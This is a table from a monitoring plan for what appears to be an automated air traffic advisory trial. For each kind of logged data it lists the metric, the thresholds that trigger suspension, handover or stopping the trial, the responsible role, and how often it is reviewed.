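| Tracks from each data source, with arrival times | Data age and disagreement between sources | 12 seconds without an update: no new clearances near that aircraft | Duty engineer | Live, with a weekly summary |
| Time of each radar update, decision and transmission | Response time | More than 6 seconds: reduce traffic or hand over | Duty engineer | Live, with a weekly summary |
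| Every proposed clearance, including blocked and rejected ones | Clearances that do not ensure separation | One that the monitor missed: suspend that type of clearance | Safety manager | Daily |
| Readbacks and aircraft responses | Clearances not followed | No response after 30 seconds: alert the supervisor | Duty supervisor | Live |
| Predicted and actual paths | Share outside the 95% ranges | Cumulative-sum alarm: investigate, and widen safety margins meanwhile | Modelling engineer | Weekly |
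| Controllers' decisions, reasons and response times | Unsafe advice accepted in simulator sessions | A rise on the previous month: suspend live advice | Training manager | Monthly |
| Alarms, maintenance work and handovers | Time to take over, and fallback failures | Any failed fallback: stop the trial | Operations manager | After each event |
| Versions of software, training data, settings and airspace | Changes since the last approval | Any untested change: keep the approved version, or stop if the airspace has changed | Configuration manager | Before each release |
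| Losses of separation, close calls and staff concerns | Events without a matching offline test | Older than 30 days: no move to the next stage | Test manager, independent of the developers | Weekly |
| A random sample of uneventful hours | Faults that nobody reported | Any serious fault: add a test, and search older logs for the same fault | Instructors from another unit | Monthly |
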